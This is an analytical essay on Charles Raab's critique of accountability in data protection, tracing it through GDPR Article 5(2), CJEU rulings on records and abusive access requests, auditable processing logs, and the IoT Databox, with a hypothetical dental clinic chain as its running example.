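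Raab worries that interests and pressures will affect the proxies' judgement, especially as the Project also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation. The Centre wanted agents to charge affordable fees and still run a viable business, so they would depend on the companies they assess for their income. The Working Party warned that the certification of goods had shown "a tendency towards the bottom", because certifiers who compete on price may relax their procedures. It wanted legal rules on quality and a role for the authorities in "certifying the certifiers".

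Raab also argues that authorities and private agents are themselves stewards, because the public entrusts responsibilities to them, so they too must give accounts that others can challenge. Civil society groups might help because they are in principle "congenitally independent", but they would also have to be accountable. In its *Madrid Declaration* (2009), The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, had already called for a new international privacy framework with "the full participation of civil society". The commissioners adopted their own text two days later. Privacy advocates had attended earlier meetings on it, but according to Hunton only data protection authorities could join the final drafting session.

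Raab wants the same openness when an organisation tailors the requirements. If it adopts only some of the nine fundamentals, outsiders should be able to see its reasons and evidence, and to challenge the certifier who approved the selection. He directs this demand at the Project, but it applies equally to the Working Party, which saw "no option but 'custom built' solutions" and left the choice of measures to controllers, subject to guidance. Larkfield might decide that a chain of clinics is too small to need regular audits. The Working Party would probably have disagreed, since it thought even a small controller might need rigorous safeguards for electronic health data. But patients could not raise that objection unless they knew that Larkfield had dropped the audits. Tailoring is sensible, since a corner shop with a mailing list does not need a hospital's compliance programme, and Raab's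 demand allows it as long as the organisation gives its reasons.

### Where the chain of overseers could end

If every proxy owes an account to someone, that person or body may owe one as well. An authority supervises the certifier and a court reviews the authority, but someone may then ask who supervises the court. Raab does not say where this chain ends. An endless chain would defeat its purpose, because nobody could rely on a verdict until the next overseer had confirmed it.

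The courts are one place where the chain of oversight can end. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners provided for judicial oversight of the authorities' decisions. A judgment is final after the last appeal, which ends the dispute but doesn't guarantee that the judges were right.

Raab's premises suggest that the chain of accountability could lead back to the public. If authorities and certifiers are the public's stewards, they should account to the public for their own work. No final checker is then needed, as long as each checker is free to contradict the others. The public needed these proxies because it lacked the skill or patience to test accounts itself, but it may find a proxy's account of its own work much easier to test. Larkfield's patients may not be able to read server logs, but they would understand a report that a certifier had inspected 500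 clinics, taken a fee from each and certified them all. A journalist could then compare that certifier with a stricter one.

This solution suits public authorities better than private certifiers. A company hires its certifier, and the public hasn't entrusted the certifier with anything, so a duty to report to the public would have to come from the law.

### Accountability across borders

The quality of a country's courts and regulators also matters when data go abroad. The Directive relied on judgements of whether the receiving country's law and enforcement gave adequate protection. The Project began as a search for a better way to govern such transfers, under which an organisation would remain accountable wherever it processed the data. Raab reports that Bennett examined this idea in a newsletter article of August 2010 and concluded that accountability is no substitute for judgements of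 adequacy and that both are necessary. Bennett thought that companies often gave superficial assurances, which only external and independent auditing could verify. He wanted answers about their complaint handling, privacy officers, management and staff training.

The Galway paper itself supports this conclusion. If Larkfield sent its records to a contractor abroad, it would still answer to its home authority, but that authority might have no power to inspect the contractor. The Centre acknowledged that trusted transfers require enforcement agencies to rely on oversight by their counterparts in other jurisdictions. Somebody therefore has to judge whether those counterparts are competent, which is part of judging adequacy.

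### Unfinished proposals

Raab acknowledges that he was judging drafts. He calls the Madrid Resolution a sketch and expected more from the Project. The Working Party left the details to later guidance because it doubted that one set of measures could fit every controller. The Centre presented both its papers as documents for discussion, and the Paris paper ends with three issues for later work: how remedies would work, how to choose a method of validation, and on what basis to recognise private agents. The Centre also had not settled when measurement should take place.

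Missing detail is therefore weak evidence against either scheme. The Centre's choice of open questions is stronger evidence, because they concern how to check and correct organisations, and none concerns what an account to the public should contain. Yet the Centre was familiar with the fuller idea. In the Galway phase, the group's working definition was that accountability "goes beyond responsibility" by making an organisation answerable for its actions, and in the Paris paper the Centre wrote of expectations that organisations will "report, explain and be answerable". Nearly nine years after that paper, CIPL (2019), as the Centre now abbreviates its name, still listed as a common question whether accountability is just another way of saying "comply with the law".

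## The GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance, judged by Raab's test

The GDPR turned accountability into a binding duty. Under Article 5(2), the controller "shall be responsible for, and be able to demonstrate ..." the principles in Article 5(1), such as lawfulness, transparency, accuracy and security. The article labels this duty "accountability" in brackets. "Responsible for" has the meaning that Raab found throughout the policy documents. "Demonstrate" could go further than that, but only if somebody receives the demonstration, and Article 5(2) does not name a recipient.

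The Working Party's draft had named the supervisory authority, and the Madrid Resolution had named data subjects as well. Article 24, which repeats the duty at greater length, also leaves the recipient out. In *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018) infer from this omission that the duty extends beyond the obvious audiences of data subjects and authorities. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which a duty to be *able* to demonstrate compliance is a duty to hold evidence. A controller that nobody questions can fulfil that duty without telling anyone anything. Whether people receive an account therefore depends on the articles that give somebody a right to ask for one.

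### Which duties reach which level

Measured against Raab's weak (reporting), stronger (questioning) and strongest (sanctions) definitions, the main GDPR duties reach different levels for different audiences.

| Duty or power | Audience | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Records of processing (Article 30) | The authority, on request | Weak, but stronger once the authority investigates |
| Impact assessment for high-risk processing (Articles 35 and 36) | The authority, if high risks remain | Stronger towards the authority, none towards the public |
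| Privacy notices (Articles 13 and 14) | Data subjects | Weak |
| Notice of a breach (Articles 33 and 34) | The authority, within 72 hours, and data subjects if the risk to them is high | Weak |
| Access to one's own data (Article 15) | The data subject who asks | Part of the stronger level |
| Complaint (Article 77) | The authority, prompted by a data subject | Stronger, through a proxy |
| Compensation (Article 82) and fines (Article 83) | Courts and authorities | Strongest |

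A record under Article 30 includes the purposes of the processing, the categories of people and data, and the recipients. Larkfield's record would show that the clinics process health data for dental treatment and send some of it to a laboratory, but not that the server went unrepaired for three months.

An impact assessment comes closer to an account in Raab's sense, because the controller has to explain why the processing is necessary and how it will deal with the risks. Under Article 35(9), the controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". This is the nearest the GDPR comes to Raab's wish that the audience help to produce the account. But the controller doesn't have to publish the assessment, or even a summary. The Canadian policy of 2002, which Raab criticised, did require departments to publish summaries.

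The right of access, like the access that the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had proposed, covers a person's own file but not the controller's general conduct. To question that conduct, a Larkfield patient has to complain to the authority and hope that it investigates. Bennett and Raab point out that Article 80 makes it possible for a non-profit organisation to represent people even without their mandate, but add that class actions on behalf of data subjects are very rare.

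The GDPR therefore reaches Raab's strongest level of accountability mainly in the relationship between controllers and authorities. Data subjects receive reports, can check part of the evidence, and can complain to the authorities or go to court. Raab also wanted the wider public to be able to dispute an organisation's account of its own conduct, but no article of the GDPR gives the public the materials to do so.

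### Accountability as a burden of proof

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law is final, treats Article 5(2) chiefly as a rule about evidence. The controller must be able to show that it complies with each principle, so it bears the burden of proof. If a patient complains that Larkfield has kept her X-rays for longer than it needs them, Larkfield has to justify keeping them that long.

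The CJEU considered the limits of this duty in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte électronique judiciaire)* (2023), case C-60/22. The German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees had rejected an asylum application on the basis of an electronic file. The applicant sued, and the Office sent the file to the administrative court in Wiesbaden through an electronic mailbox run by another public body. The Wiesbaden court asked the Office for a complete record of its processing and for the arrangement dividing responsibility among the joint controllers, those who decide together about the data, but the Office produced neither. The Wiesbaden court then asked the CJEU whether these failures made the processing unlawful, which would entitle the applicant to have the data erased or their use restricted.

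The CJEU said no, for three reasons. First, Article 6 exhaustively lists the grounds that make processing lawful, and keeping records is not among them. Second, the legislators separated the principles from the controller's general obligations, such as record-keeping, and set higher maximum fines for breaching the principles (€20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover) than for missing records (€10 million or 2 per cent). Third, a missing record does not in itself prove harm to anyone's rights. The proper remedies are an order from the authority, a complaint, or compensation for any damage.

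This ruling separates an organisation's conduct from its account of that conduct, as Raab did. It also makes practical sense, because if a gap in the paperwork made processing unlawful, a patient might be able to demand the deletion of records that her dentist still needs, and an authority might order the deletion of every patient's records. But the outcome shows that a controller may face few consequences for a missing account. German law forbids fines against public bodies, and the CJEU thought the other remedies sufficient. To get compensation, the applicant would have had to prove that the missing document caused damage. The Wiesbaden court could use the file to decide the case, even without the applicant's consent.

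The burden of proof has strengths as a form of account-giving. The controller has to answer an opponent, under common rules of evidence, in front of somebody who can reach a verdict. Raab wanted the opponent and the common rules, but never settled who would reach the verdict. However, the controller has to prove only that it followed the law. Larkfield might show that it was entitled to keep the X-rays without explaining why it had designed its systems to keep everything. The controller also has to answer only after somebody has brought a dispute, and usually only about that person's data.

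A later judgment extended the burden to more parties. According to *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026), the Court held on 2 December 2025 that the operator of an online marketplace may be a joint controller with a user who posts unlawful content containing personal data. The operator cannot rely on the liability exemptions in EU e-commerce law to limit its data protection duties. A person described in a stranger's advertisement has entrusted nothing to the marketplace, just as the person in a credit file has entrusted nothing to the agency. The judgment gives such a person a second controller to question, which matters most when the user is anonymous or has no money.

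### Who may ask, and why

On 19 March 2026, the CJEU ruled that a controller may refuse a request for access to personal data as abusive if the person made it solely to claim compensation afterwards for an alleged infringement (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). The case began when a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later.

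The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CJEU* that even a first request can be abusive, but the controller faces a high burden in proving abusive intent. It must show that the person was not genuinely interested in verifying whether the processing was lawful. The Court also strengthened the right of access. Mondaq reports in *CJEU Rules on GDPR Access Rights and Abuse of Rights* that people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the right itself. A controller that wrongly refuses an account may therefore have to pay for the refusal, as it would under Raab's strongest definition.

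The test of motive fits Raab's scheme as long as courts apply it narrowly. The audience for an account is supposed to check whether processing is lawful, and somebody who provokes an infringement for money is not doing that. But Raab's strongest definition of accountability includes both questioning and sanctions. A patient who suspects that Larkfield lost her file, and who asks for her data because she means to sue if she is right, is using the access right as he would want. Courts have to read the words "solely" and "abusive" in a way that protects her request.

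The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in 2025, would make it easier for controllers to refuse requests. According to *Brillen Rottler*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a controller could charge a fee or turn down a request if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Arthur Cox contrasts this lighter burden with the Court's ruling. In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party, and the European Data Protection Supervisor suggested that the legislators reconsider the lighter burden. The wording about purposes deserves as much attention, because an employee collecting evidence about her dismissal, or a journalist investigating what a company knows, has aims beyond data protection.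 Either might produce the kind of rival account that Raab had in mind.

The Commission also wants to reduce record-keeping. Article 30 already exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless, for example, they handle health data or process data more than occasionally. In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the threshold to 750 employees and requiring records below it only where the processing is likely to create a high risk. Larkfield would probably still need records, because it holds health data on 400,000 people. Only authorities can demand these records, so the public would lose no document it now receives. But an exempt company would still have to prove its compliance under Article 5(2), and without records it might find it hard to reconstruct its own conduct when a customer or an authority asks about it.

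### Logs that a machine can check

Records of this kind describe types of processing, but critics have asked for evidence of individual events. In his chapter of the 2012 book, Bennett distinguished accountability of policy, procedures and practice. A clinic may have a written rule that staff delete old files, train them to follow it and put a manager in charge, yet still keep the files. Bennett thought few organisations accounted for their practice.

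In *Strong Accountability*, Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer (2014) built on this third layer. They adopted Raab's points that an account may contain bias or propaganda, and that its audience needs to see the underlying data and how the organisation produced the account. They objected that the records required by the 2012 draft of the GDPR would not let an auditor check whether a controller had handled data as it promised. The objection still holds for the final Article 30, which requires records of purposes and categories. Their alternative, "strong accountability", combines precise legal commitments, evidence of actual data handling and independent audits.

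They illustrate it with PPL, a language for writing privacy policies that software can process. It works in four steps:

1. The data subject and the controller each state their terms, including the purposes for which the controller may use the data. The software checks whether the two sets of terms are compatible.
2. If they are, it attaches a joint agreement to the data. The agreement contains obligations, each with a trigger, an action and a deadline.
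3. The system writes a time-stamped entry in a log whenever a trigger or an action occurs.
4. An analysis program compares the log with the agreement and identifies any event, or missing event, that broke it.

Suppose Larkfield agrees to delete a patient's phone number within 30 days of using it to confirm her identity. It uses the number on 1 March. If the log records no deletion by 31 March, the program reports a breach, regardless of any assurances on Larkfield's website.

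This works only if the log is accurate. Butin and colleagues want to prevent anyone from inventing entries, altering them undetected or reading them without permission. They consider invented entries the hardest to rule out, because preventing them depends on the architecture of the whole system, which the controller runs. They therefore want data protection authorities to accredit the auditors and to punish forged accounts especially severely. They also recognise that logs can contain personal data, which creates a new risk of breaches, so they recommend recording only what an auditor needs. This is a more practical answer to confidentiality concerns than anything in Raab's chapter.

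Such logs would remove one of Raab's main worries, that outsiders see only the result and have to trust whoever calculated it. But the program can test conduct only against terms the parties have already written. If Larkfield's agreement covers the deletion of phone numbers but omits repairs to the server, the program will report full compliance for the three months the server was exposed. It also cannot judge whether Larkfield needed the phone numbers in the first place. Butin and his colleagues recognise part of this problem, that a controller could stretch a listed purpose such as "marketing" to cover almost anything. They suggest that controllers add a fuller statement of what they intend. That statement would be closer to an account than the log is, because a reader could dispute it.

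Logs mostly add to the raw material and make a weak account much harder to falsify. They reach the stronger level when someone outside the organisation is allowed to use them to ask a question that the agreement's drafters did not foresee. An accredited auditor might do this, but only if the authority instructs auditors to look beyond the program's result.

### An account for people at home

Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree start with the audience for the account. They study the "Internet of Things", household objects such as thermostats and smart plugs that collect data and send them over the internet. Many of these devices have no screen, and residents often cannot tell what data they collect or who receives them. Urquhart and colleagues summarise Raab's three levels and find them useful for orientation, but object that the levels do not "pin down the precise dimensions of a good 'account'".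 They divide the duty in Article 5(2) into complying with the principles and demonstrating compliance to the relevant people, and they look for a design that does both.

Their design, the IoT Databox, is a small computer that stores a household's data at home. Companies that want to use the data supply an app, which runs on the box and sends out only its results. Before installing an app, a resident goes through a "manifest", a layered notice that explains the purpose and the risks and lets the resident choose which data the app may use and how often. The box enforces these choices and logs every use of the data. A dashboard lets residents inspect the log, preview results before they leave the house and stop the processing immediately.

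One of their examples is an app that helps to price home insurance. It uses electricity readings to estimate the probability that the house is occupied at each time of day, combines this with alarm and door sensor data, and sends the insurer a score. An inspection screen shows the resident each stage. The resident could then object that the house looks empty at night because everyone is asleep with the lights off. This would be a rival account in Raab's sense, based on the same readings and on knowledge that the insurer lacks. The resident can also sanction the insurer without a regulator, by revoking access and so ending its supply of data.

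The Databox therefore goes further towards the stronger level than Butin's logs, because its audience is the residents, who know the facts first-hand. But it covers only what happens on the box. Residents can see how the app produced the score, but not what the insurer does with it or why an empty house should cost more to insure. Some devices send their data to the manufacturer first, and the box cannot control that copy. Residents can refuse access as a sanction, but this may be expensive if the insurer charges more to people who refuse. The designers concede that technology cannot force a company to write its manifest in plain language. They describe the inspection screen as a first step and report no trial of whether residents understood it or used it to challenge anyone.

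A home also contains more than one data subject. Electricity readings that help one resident question an insurer may also show that resident when a partner came home. Urquhart and colleagues provide separate user accounts and sharing permissions for this reason. Raab places the audience outside the organisation and says little about conflicts of interest within that audience, but giving one member of a household a full account can invade another's privacy.

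### The defence of accountability programmes

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership has continued to defend the approach that Raab criticised. In later papers it argues that accountability extends from the legal minimum to voluntary programmes that go further, and that accountability needs agreed elements that outsiders can assess. This answers part of Raab's complaint that nobody had explained what a demonstration would contain. If everyone agrees that a programme must include, say, staff training and a procedure for breaches, an assessor knows what to look for and can compare companies. Voluntary programmes can also include a public report, which the law does not require.

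But an assessor can confirm that every element is present and still learn little about particular decisions, such as Larkfield's delay in repairing its server. Agreeing on the elements in advance also limits what the assessment will consider, which is the problem Raab found with official accounts. The elements would serve his purpose better if patients' groups or other outsiders helped choose them and assessors published their findings.

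By 2018, Bennett and Raab could no longer clearly separate the voluntary and legal parts of such programmes. The GDPR had incorporated codes of practice, privacy seals and impact assessments, many of which came from self-regulation outside Europe. They suggested that privacy governance everywhere might now rest on a shared model, in which regulators advise organisations on which tools to use and stand ready to enforce the law. Organisations have to show "a capacity to comply with law". If an authority investigates, they can point to an impact assessment, a code or their managers' attention as evidence of due diligence. This fairly describes how Article 5(2) works in practice, and it is much closer to the industry project of 2009 than to an account that the public can dispute.

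Bennett and Raab also warned against judging a tool by its name. A code of practice may be used to hold an organisation to account, reduce its risks or make its employees more sensitive to ethical questions, and it will work differently in each case. They found it "far from clear" how the measures the OECD grouped under accountability, from better security to privacy seals, fitted together. In newer work, the Information Accountability Foundation, which took over the original accountability project, wanted organisations that analyse large collections of data to consider who benefits, who is at risk and whether a less risky method would achieve the same gains. The answers would supply reasons for the analysis, and could form the core of an account in Raab's sense if organisations published them.

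The authorities receive most of the demonstrations of compliance under the GDPR, but Bennett and Raab reported that the new law had exposed shortcomings in the authorities' ability to understand and keep up with technological change, and that privacy advocates often had a better grasp of technical developments. An advocacy group with that expertise may be better able than the authority to find the weak point in a company's evidence, but under Article 30 only the authority can demand the company's records.
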